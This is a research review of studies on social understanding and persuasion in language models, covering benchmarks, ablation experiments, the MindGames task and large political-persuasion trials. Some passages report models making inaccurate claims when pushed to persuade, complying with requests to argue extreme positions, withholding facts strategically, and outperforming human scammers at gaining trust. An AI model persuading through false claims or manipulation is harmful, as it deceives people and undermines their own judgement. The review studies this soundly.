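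Controlling for date and size still leaves other common causes. Developers train their models on much of the same internet text, copy one another's methods and try to do well on the same benchmarks. Many entries on public leaderboards are modified copies of a few original models. Ilić and Gignac cut their 3,862 entries to 591, partly to remove such near-duplicates.

One task in Kearns's data, spotting the sarcastic statement in a pair, comes close to testing social understanding. It loaded strongly on the same factor as choosing the funniest misspelling of a name and judging what caused an event, and some logic tasks loaded moderately on it. This gives no sign of a separate social ability, but spotting sarcasm in print is a small part of understanding people and doesn't involve interacting with them.

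A real test of social skill would probably correlate with the general factor too, if only because newer and larger models would do better on it. A high correlation between social and general ability is therefore weak evidence that the two rely on the same processes in a model. A low correlation would be more surprising among models than among people, if the social test was reliable and the models varied widely in general ability.

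### Recognising a good response

Language models do very well on multiple-choice tests about emotions. In 2025, Katja Schlegel and two colleagues gave six models five ability tests of emotional intelligence. The models averaged 81% correct, compared with 56% for people in earlier research. ChatGPT-4 also wrote new questions for all five tests, and people found these about as difficult as the originals. This makes it less likely that the models had memorised the answers.

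One would expect models that reason well in words to score high on emotional intelligence tests, since people's scores on these tests depend heavily on general intelligence. A model's score also means something different from a person's. Someone who can pick out a calming reply has probably had some practice at calming people, but a model may have learned to recognise such replies from text alone.

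*PERSO* (Zamani, Esfahanian and colleagues, 2026) used real attempts at persuasion from the Reddit forum ChangeMyView, where people post an opinion, invite others to argue against it, and award a "delta" to any reply that changes their mind. The researchers chose 200 posts, each with one reply that earned a delta and another that received an answer but no delta.

They gave models two kinds of task. In the first, the model read the post and both replies, then rated how persuasive each reply was to choose the one more likely to have worked. In the second, it read the post and one reply, then predicted what the poster would believe, feel and intend in their next message. It made each prediction by choosing among four options, which Gemini 2.5 Pro had written with access to the poster's actual message.

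The table gives the percentage of correct answers for some of the models, without step-by-step reasoning for the Qwen and DeepSeek models.

| Model | Choosing the successful reply | Belief | Emotion | Intention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4B | 60.5 | 50.0 | 20.5 | 54.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 67.5 | 76.0 | 35.8 | 72.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 69.0 | 73.8 | 36.0 | 69.8 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 62.0 | 80.0 | 39.8 | 75.0 |
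| Qwen-3.5-397B | 76.0 | 80.5 | 41.0 | 75.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 71.5 | 83.0 | 59.0 | 80.5 |
| Guessing | 50.0 | 25.0 | 25.0 | 25.0 |

Zamani and colleagues conclude that the two kinds of ability are related but distinct. From their 15 sets of results, we calculate that a model's average score for predicting mental states correlates at about .60 with its score for choosing replies. The 95% confidence interval is already wide, at about .13 to .85, and it assumes 15 independent models, although three of the Qwen models appear twice.

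Measurement error also lowers this correlation. With only 200 pairs of replies, chance could account for almost half of the variance between models in how often they choose the successful reply. Spearman's correction for this error would then raise the correlation to about .8, which would be much weaker evidence that the two abilities are separate.

The main evidence for separation comes from the three DeepSeek models. V4-Pro was the best of them at predicting beliefs, emotions and intentions but the worst at choosing the successful reply. It scored seven percentage points below V3.2 on that second task, a difference of 14 pairs out of 200. If two models were equally good and their errors were independent, a gap at least that large would arise by chance in about one comparison in seven. The result is a good reason to test V4-Pro on more pairs, but it does not yet show that the two skills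 are separate.

Zamani and colleagues call the choice between replies "behavioral intelligence", but the model doesn't write a reply or try to persuade anyone. In this report's terms, both tasks measure knowledge about people. A better test of social skill would count how many of V4-Pro's own replies changed the poster's mind.

Choosing between replies is also a weak test of targeted persuasion. The successful reply always had more upvotes from other readers than the unsuccessful one, so a model could do well by choosing the argument that most people would like. Always choosing the longer reply would have been right 65.5% of the time, more often than V4-Pro was. When the researchers removed 33 pairs in which the successful reply was longer by a factor of nearly five or more, the best model's score fell from 76% to 71%.

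Letting the largest Qwen model reason step by step before answering raised its accuracy on emotions from 41% to 49%, but lowered it from 80.5% to 79% on beliefs and from 76% to 73% on choosing replies. The drop on replies amounts to six pairs, so it could easily be chance. If social understanding in models were just general reasoning applied to people, the extra reasoning should have improved scores on all three. Instead, it seems to help with feelings that a post only hints at, but not with judging which argument will work.

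### Producing one

In *Social Arena*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had models write responses instead of choosing them. In one of their 5,702 scenarios, two former colleagues, Alex and Jamie, meet in a café. Alex's start-up has just raised money, while Jamie has worked three weekends in a row at their old company, which is reorganising. The model plays Alex and writes what Alex thinks the two of them feel, want and know, and then what Alex says and does next.

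Trained annotators compared the responses of two anonymous models, explained their preferences, and judged the thoughts and the behaviour separately. At least three people judged each comparison. Wang and colleagues turned the results into Elo ratings, which chess organisations use to rank players by whom they have beaten. Each pair of the 15 models appeared in 50 to 80 comparisons, so each model's rating is based on at least 700 comparisons.

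The annotators' comments suggest that models understand social situations better than they act in them. Six of the ten most common themes concerned behaviour, and most comments on those themes were negative. Models often failed to calm a conflict or to see a problem through to a solution. By contrast, annotators praised how well models stayed in character about as often as they criticised it.

This pattern resembles the gap between knowledge and conduct in people, but the number of comments is a poor measure of its size. Annotators may find it easier to say what is wrong with a remark than with a list of inferred beliefs and desires. They may also expect more from behaviour, since almost any remark could be improved, unlike a correct inference. The scenarios also end after a single response, so Jamie never reacts. Damasio saw this limitation, among others, in EVR's tests, and EVR might have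 done well on these scenarios too.

Wang and colleagues make the stronger claim that social intelligence is "largely orthogonal to problem-solving abilities", or almost unrelated to them. They point to pairs of models with similar scores in science, programming and multi-step tasks but very different ratings for social intelligence. For example, Qwen3.5-397B did about as well as Qwen3-Max on the technical benchmarks but was well behind it in the social comparisons.

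Such pairs are common even when two abilities are closely related. If social and general ability correlated at .70 across models, and both followed a bell curve, about a quarter of all pairs would be in opposite order on the two measures, or about 26 of the 105 pairs among 15 models. The overall ranking also fits a general factor, because large commercial models took the top three places and smaller models came last.

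The pairs do show that technical scores don't reliably predict how well a particular model will handle a social situation. Post-training and a difference in ability are equally plausible explanations. A developer might train a model to give short, efficient answers that help with programming but seem cold in a conversation with a struggling friend. Retesting each model with an instruction to be warm and tactful would help distinguish these explanations.

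Rankings also changed between kinds of scenario, and no model was best at everything. Similarly, studies of people found that measures of social behaviour often correlated only weakly with one another. "Social ability" may therefore be too broad a term for models as well, and skill at comforting a friend may be a poor predictor of skill at changing someone's mind.

### Switching off units

Comparisons between models can't show whether social and general ability rely on different processes within a single model. Researchers can investigate this by switching off chosen parts of a model, whereas neuropsychologists have to wait for patients with suitable injuries. A model processes text through many units, each of which computes a number that affects later steps. Switching off a unit usually means setting its number to zero.

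Researchers choose the units using a method from brain imaging. They give the model two sets of texts that differ only in whether they require the ability in question. For theory of mind, one set might describe a person with an outdated belief, and the other an outdated photograph. Both require the reader to keep track of something false, but only the first requires thinking about a mind. The researchers then switch off the units that respond most strongly to the first set relative to the second, and see which abilities get worse.

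Badr AlKhamissi and colleagues had used this method for language in 18 models. Switching off the units that responded most to language badly impaired performance on language tasks, while switching off randomly chosen units did not. The researchers also looked for units specialised for reasoning and social understanding, but found them only in some models.

In 2025, Yassine Jamaa and colleagues tested theory of mind and mathematics more thoroughly, in 11 language models and five models that also process images. They switched off the units picked out by each kind of text and, as controls, random units and the units that had responded least. If the two abilities relied on separate parts of a model, losing the units picked out by one kind of text should have harmed the matching ability most. Instead, the units picked out by the mathematics texts often mattered more to theory of mind than those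 picked out by the theory of mind texts.

One interpretation is that models use many of the same mechanisms for both abilities. Another is that the method may have picked the wrong units, because in the controls, switching off the least responsive units sometimes did more damage than switching off the most responsive ones. A unit can respond strongly to stories about beliefs without being needed to answer questions about them, just as a brain area can be active during a task that patients can still do after that area is damaged. Jamaa and colleagues also question whether the method identifies units that an ability depends on, so the experiment casts more doubt on the method than on the idea that the abilities are separate.

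Research published in February 2026 found that theory of mind in language models is linked to pragmatic language, the use of context to work out what a speaker means. This makes sense, because understanding a hint requires some idea of what the speaker wants. The finding also resembles the results from patients with right-hemisphere damage who took indirect commands literally. But a link between two social abilities doesn't show that either is separate from general reasoning, since both could depend on it.

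The most useful result would be a double dissociation within one model, between social tasks and equally difficult mathematics. Researchers would also need to choose which units to damage using one set of questions and test the effects using another, so that the result did not depend on the wording of a few stories. To learn about social skill as well as social knowledge, they could then have the damaged model talk to people and test whether it could still identify what those people wanted.

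## From 2025: language models tested at targeted persuasion

Most persuasion experiments with language models measure only how far people change their minds, so a model can do well through generic persuasion alone. MindGames, a task from 2025, is designed so that only targeted persuasion can succeed.

### The MindGames task

A persuader tries to get a listener to choose a particular one of three policy proposals. Each proposal affects three things, which makes nine facts in all. The persuader knows all nine, but the listener doesn't know four. In Moore and colleagues' example, the proposals concern AI policy, and the listener wants more safety, faster development and more public trust. The persuader wants proposal A, while the listener starts out preferring C. The listener doesn't know that A would speed up development, that C would reduce safety, or that B would both speed up development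 and raise trust.

Suppose the listener gives a proposal one point for each effect it likes and takes one away for each effect it dislikes. The totals could then be:

| What the listener knows | A | B | C | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only what it knew at the start | 0 | 0 | 1 | C |
| Also the facts about A and C | 1 | 0 | 0 | A |
| Everything | 1 | 2 | 0 | B |

The listener stays with C if the persuader reveals nothing and switches to B if the persuader reveals everything. To win, the persuader has to reveal the missing facts about A and C and withhold the two about B. What the listener knows and wants changes from game to game, so no fixed argument works. The persuader can see this information in the "revealed" condition but has to ask for it or infer it in the "hidden" condition.

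The first results appeared in *Do Large Language Models Have a Planning Theory of Mind?* (2025). People did significantly better than OpenAI's o1-preview at persuasion when the task required finding out what the listener believed and wanted. The model did better than people in an easier version that required little of this.

### A listener immune to rhetoric

In February 2026, Moore and colleagues reported three experiments with o3, a newer OpenAI model that reasons step by step before answering. The table gives the percentage of games that o3 and human persuaders each won.

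| Listener | o3, hidden | People, hidden | o3, revealed | People, revealed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rational bot | 6 | 29 | 65 | 22 |
| People playing assigned roles | 51 | 34 | 66 | 35 |
| People with their own views | 43 | 37 | 94 | 54 |

The bot in the first experiment answered direct questions truthfully but never volunteered information. It changed its choice only when new facts made another proposal better for it, so flattery and eloquence had no effect. o3 succeeded about three times as often as people when the bot's knowledge and preferences were visible, but people succeeded almost five times as often as o3 when this information had to be obtained by asking.

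Moore and colleagues also worked out how often a persuader would win by revealing facts at random. If the persuader draws *n* facts, with repeats allowed, the chance of winning is

(7/9)ⁿ × [1 − 2(6/7)ⁿ + (5/7)ⁿ]

The first part is the chance of avoiding both harmful facts, and the part in brackets is the chance of then drawing both useful ones. In the hidden condition, o3 revealed 5.3 facts per game on average. The formula gives about 7% for five or six facts, so o3 did no better than random choice would. People revealed only 2.5 facts per game, which would win 2% to 5% of games if the facts were chosen at random. They won 29%, so they must have chosen their facts with some care. They also asked more questions per game than o3 did (6.1 against 4.7).

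Moore and colleagues suggest that the task has two steps: finding out what the listener knows and wants, and working out which facts will change its choice. o3 seems to have failed at the first and excelled at the second. People did no better when they were told what the listener knew and wanted, so the second step probably held them back.

The results don't show why o3 failed. Moore and colleagues interpret them as a sign that o3 lacks causal theory of mind, an understanding of beliefs and wishes as causes of behaviour. On their account, o3 can match a list of wishes to a list of facts but doesn't see why it should ask about the wishes first. They accept that it may instead have planned badly over several steps or lost track of who knew what. Their set-up could have made planning harder, because o3 received only the messages from the current conversation and may have had to rebuild its plan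 at every turn.

The bot could also have put o3 at a disadvantage. Another model, GPT-4o, sorted the persuader's messages into facts and questions, and the bot gave a stock reply to anything that was neither. A model trained on ordinary conversation may rely on listeners to mention what matters to them. But people did better with the same bot, so its odd behavior can't be the whole explanation unless it hindered o3 more than it hindered them.

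### People as listeners

o3 did much better when people took the bot's place. In the second experiment, people played the listener with assigned wishes, and received a bonus for choosing the proposal that suited those wishes best. o3 won 51% of the hidden games and human persuaders won 34%. With only 43 and 44 games, that difference could easily be chance. o3's lead in the revealed condition, 66% to 35%, was statistically significant.

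o3 improved partly because people volunteer information. For example, a listener might reveal what they want by asking which option would do most for the environment. o3 asked only 0.4 questions per game in the hidden condition and still won half the time.

However, o3 was not using this information to pick the right facts. Moore and colleagues calculated what the bot would have chosen after receiving the same facts, and o3 would have won only 2% of the hidden games. The human persuaders' win rate would also have fallen, from 34% to 2%. Both must have succeeded in ways that would not have worked on the bot.

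Some of those ways were harmless. When two proposals seemed equally good, the bot stayed with its first choice, but a person could agree to the one the persuader wanted. In 19% of games, the human listener made a better choice for their assigned wishes than the bot would have, and they never made a worse one. So the persuaders don't seem to have won by tricking people into bad choices.

In the third experiment, the listeners had their own views, which the researchers had asked about in a survey. Persuaders could now also try to change what listeners cared about. When the survey answers were hidden from persuaders, o3 won 43% of games and people won 37%, again not a significant difference. When persuaders could see the answers, o3 won 17 of 18 games and people won 54%. This lead remained significant when the researchers used looser rules for excluding games. o3 also appeared to gain more than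 people did from seeing the answers, but that result was less robust.

Moore and colleagues dropped 182 of 413 games in the second experiment, and 224 of 422 in the third, because the listener did not initially choose the proposal that best matched their assigned or stated wishes. Listeners made this choice before any conversation, so the persuader could not have influenced it. But the remaining games were few and probably involved unusually careful listeners.

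These results fit the prediction that a model trained on text would persuade well with general arguments, or when told what the listener believed. They also suggest that people rarely need to do what the bot required. In the hidden condition, human persuaders asked 6.1 questions per game with the bot but only 1.6 and 1.3 with people. The targeted persuasion that MindGames isolates is therefore a real skill, but it may contribute little to success in a short conversation with a cooperative stranger.

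### Changing beliefs by acting

o3 dates from April 2025, so its weakness may not have lasted. Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues (2026), in *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation*, tested newer models on a related task. The model had to give characters certain beliefs by moving them and various objects around a simulated building. To make Olivia wrongly believe that the coffee machine is in the kitchen, for example, it could let her see the machine there, send her out and then move it. Harder tasks concerned what one person thinks that another believes, or had up to three such goals to meet at once.

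GPT-5 completed about 80% of the 600 tasks and was the only one of the six models that outperformed the human participants. It succeeded in 80% of the tasks that required creating a false belief, compared with 48% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 36% for Claude Opus 4.1 and 34% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, by our calculation from the published counts. People did about as well as Claude Sonnet 4.5 on these tasks. GPT-5's success rate varied more than people's between settings such as a hospital and a wedding, so it may have relied partly on familiar associations.

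This makes it less likely that newer models are bad at planning several steps ahead to change what someone believes. It doesn't show that they have overcome o3's difficulty, because the characters had no wishes to discover and always went where the model sent them. The task resembles the part of MindGames that o3 already did well, which was working out what to do with known beliefs. A newer model would have to play against the bot in the hidden condition to show that it had learned to ask.

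### Training, prompts and facts

MindGames is small and artificial. In the largest study of persuasion by language models, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), 76,977 British adults each talked with one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a position from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. The researchers compared their answers with those of people who had not had a persuasive conversation.

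Post-training raised persuasiveness by up to 51%. In the most successful method, a second model predicted how far each of at least 12 possible replies would change the person's mind, and the system sent the reply with the largest predicted effect. This added 2.3 points on average to the effect of open models that had received only basic conversational training. One small model's effect rose from about 6 points to 9, matching that of a far larger commercial model. Models that commercial developers had already trained heavily gained much less. Training models to imitate 9,000 successful conversations produced no significant gain.

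Ten times as much computing power in training was associated with a gain of about 1.6 points in persuasiveness, less than the 3.5-point difference between two versions of GPT-4o that differed only in post-training. This supports the idea that unequal practice limits models' persuasiveness, since the same model can become more persuasive through feedback on what persuades people.

A smaller study also found that training matters. In *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*, Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues (2026) had 835 Americans read short texts on ten political issues. Texts from a model trained on persuasive arguments shifted readers' attitudes by 0.30 standard deviations more than texts from the same model before that training. A further stage, which trained the model to prefer the more persuasive of two arguments, made no detectable difference, possibly because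 both stages used the same collection of arguments.

The wording of the instructions also mattered in the British study. Hackenburg and colleagues told models to follow one of eight strategies. Telling them to provide facts and evidence worked best, and was 27% more effective than simply asking them to be as persuasive as possible. Two of the strategies that depend most on the listener did worse than the simple request: moral reframing, which presents a position in terms of the listener's values, and deep canvassing, in which the persuader asks about the listener's experiences and listens before arguing.

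That is evidence that the models' success didn't come from targeted persuasion, but it doesn't show that targeting is useless. Political campaigners have used deep canvassing successfully in person. The models may have done it badly, or listeners may not have wanted to discuss their experiences with a chatbot.

The more factual claims a model made, the more it persuaded, by about 0.3 points per claim. But the methods that made models more persuasive often made them less accurate. When one version of GPT-4o was told to use facts, the share of its claims that were accurate fell from 78% to 62%. The false claims were probably a by-product of making so many claims, because telling a model to invent evidence did not make it more persuasive.

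All these models were told to persuade, so the results are little evidence of whether a model would try to persuade unprompted or would refuse. Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*, found that recent GPT and Claude models refused almost every request to argue for extreme positions, while Gemini 3 Pro complied with nearly all. How often models persuaded people on such topics would therefore depend more on how developers had trained them to behave than on how well they could argue.

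### Personalization

If models are good at targeted persuasion, information about the listener should help them. Hackenburg and colleagues gave some models the listener's initial rating and explanation of it. They trained others on conversations that included these details along with age, gender and politics. Personalization added only 0.43 points on average (95% confidence interval 0.22 to 0.64), about as much as one or two extra factual claims, and no method added more than one point.

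This comparison understates how much models might gain from adapting to a listener. Models without the personal details could still read what the person wrote during the conversation and answer their objections, so the experiment measured the benefit of knowing about someone in advance. Conversations were also 41% to 52% more persuasive than a single 200-word message. Some of that advantage may come from responding to the listener, and some from conversations having room for more facts.

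Other studies found larger benefits. In 2025, Francesco Salvi and colleagues had 900 people debate either another person or GPT-4, and gave some of the persuaders information about their opponent. According to Dalmiere and colleagues' summary, GPT-4 with this information had a success rate of 64.4%, and its odds of persuading someone were 81.2% higher than those of people without it. The two figures appear to express the same result, since equally good persuaders have odds of 1 to 1, and raising those odds by 81.2% gives 1.812 to 1, or 64.4%.

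That figure compares a model that had the information with people who did not, so part of the advantage could come from GPT-4 being better at debating. Isolating the effect of personalization requires comparing the same model with and without the information, as Sandra Matz and colleagues did in 2024. In four studies with 1,788 people, they found that personalized messages from ChatGPT were more persuasive than general ones.

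Dalmiere and colleagues did not reproduce such gains. They gave GPT-4 each reader's age, gender, education and politics, along with a statement about a value that mattered to that reader. On average, its personalized texts changed attitudes no more than neutral texts did. But they did not test GPT-4 without the profiles, so the result shows that personalization was not enough to make its texts persuasive, but not whether it had any effect.

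A missing control group can also make personalization look useful. *Personalized to Persuade* (2026) describes three political experiments in which personalization appeared to be the most effective strategy. In a fourth, which included a group that received no personalized answers, personalization gave no advantage.

Whether the model guesses right about the person seems to matter too. *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026) compared general appeals for charity with appeals that fitted the reader and appeals written for a different sort of reader. Appeals that fitted the reader raised more money than general ones in one of the two studies, while appeals meant for someone else did worse than general ones in both. A persuader who isn't sure what someone is like may therefore do better with a general appeal.

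Demographic details are only a rough guide to what a person thinks at a given moment. *Sensed but Not Told* (Wei, Qu and colleagues, 2026) tested something closer to reading a listener's face. Twenty-four people in virtual-reality headsets argued with a chatbot, which received data on their heart rate and pupil size in half of the conversations. Participants moved toward the chatbot's position in 25 of the 47 conversations with the data and 12 of the 46 without it.

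With so few people, the size of this effect is very uncertain. When the chatbot received the data, it was also told to work out the person's state and adapt its tone, an instruction it didn't have otherwise. That instruction might have helped even if the data were useless. The chatbot asked fewer questions when it had the data, so any adapting it did to its listeners didn't come from asking them more.

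When not prompted to adapt, models seem to use much the same methods with everyone. *Spontaneous Persuasion* (Poungpeth, Clark and Mitra, 2026) analysed simulated conversations in which five models gave everyday advice. Logical appeals appeared in 69% of the models' turns and 23% of popular human replies to the same questions on Reddit. The mix of techniques changed little across 15 kinds of user response, including arguing and asking for facts, though models offered more encouragement to users who were upset. It changed much more with the topic, so the models seemed to adapt more to the kind of problem than to the person. But the users were simulated too, and may have given the models less to respond to than real people would.

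### Models against skilled persuaders

A model can out-persuade people who are good at targeted persuasion without being good at it itself. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared six models, the newest of which included GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, with several groups of people. The models and the people each tried to change strangers' views on British political issues in written conversations.

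The models changed people's agreement by 8.2 points more than ordinary online workers did, 5.9 more than professional canvassers and 4.6 more than elite competitive debaters. The debaters had chosen the issues and prepared for about eight hours, and they could win £1,000. None of the 275 people in the first two studies had an estimated effect as large as the models' average. When 43 debaters returned after practising against the AI that had beaten them, they improved by one point, which was not statistically significant.

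The models wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while debaters wrote 54 and took about a minute and a half. To test whether this explained the difference in persuasion, Hackenburg and colleagues made some models write short replies at human speed. Those models then made about 12 factual claims per conversation instead of 37, and did as well as the coached debaters (difference 0.0 points, 95% confidence interval −1.7 to 1.6). Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims explained 89% of the variance in persuasive effect. Averaging over groups removes most of the variation between individual conversations, so the number of claims would predict a single person's response much less well.

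The experiment suggests that the models' lead came mainly from generic persuasion. The models had instructions to rely on information, so the result doesn't show how they would do with a strategy tailored to the listener. But in 71% of their conversations, the human persuaders said they relied more on stories, the other person's values, or questions and listening than on facts. These conversations were no more persuasive than the ones in which they relied on facts, and the models outperformed them by 6.0 points.

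Making many claims might partly substitute for targeting. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that someone who hears many arguments is more likely to hear the one that matters to them. A persuader who makes 37 claims may not need to find out in advance which one matters. This approach fails in MindGames because the extra facts lead the listener to the wrong proposal, but in an ordinary argument, an irrelevant fact may do little harm.

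Part of the models' advantage may have come from how people respond to an AI rather than from the arguments. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments in which a language model wrote every reply, but some participants thought they were talking to a person. Those who thought they were talking to an AI argued back less, apparently because they saw no point in trying to change its mind, and were more persuaded. In Hackenburg's experiment, people rated the slower models as more human-like, so they may have argued back more. If so, making fewer claims would not be the only reason the slower models were less persuasive.

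Models can influence people with more than political facts. In Hackenburg's last study, people could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after a conversation. Compared with a conversation about something else, Claude Opus 4.6 raised the average gift by 21 pence and professional fundraisers raised it by 7 pence. The model again relied on information, this time about what a donation achieves. *AI Chatbots Are Better at Scamming People Than Human Scammers, Study Finds* (Prada, 2026) describes a test that depended more on trust. The test simulated a scam in which the fraudster builds a relationship before asking for money. Participants trusted the chatbot more than the human scammers and were more likely to do what it asked.

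The effects on political attitudes had mostly faded five to ten months later. The models' effect fell from 12.9 points to 1.9, and that of human persuaders fell from 7.3 to 0.4. The models' lead of 1.5 points was still statistically significant, which makes it unlikely that people had merely been polite to the chatbot.

Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, argues that results like these have not translated into persuasion outside experiments. Successful influence can be hard to detect, so the lack of visible cases is only limited evidence against it. But participants in experiments have agreed to talk and are paid for it, and the political conversations with the models and their human rivals lasted a median of 14 minutes. Outside experiments, a persuader first has to get a stranger to start talking and keep talking, and a long list of facts may be a poor way to do that.
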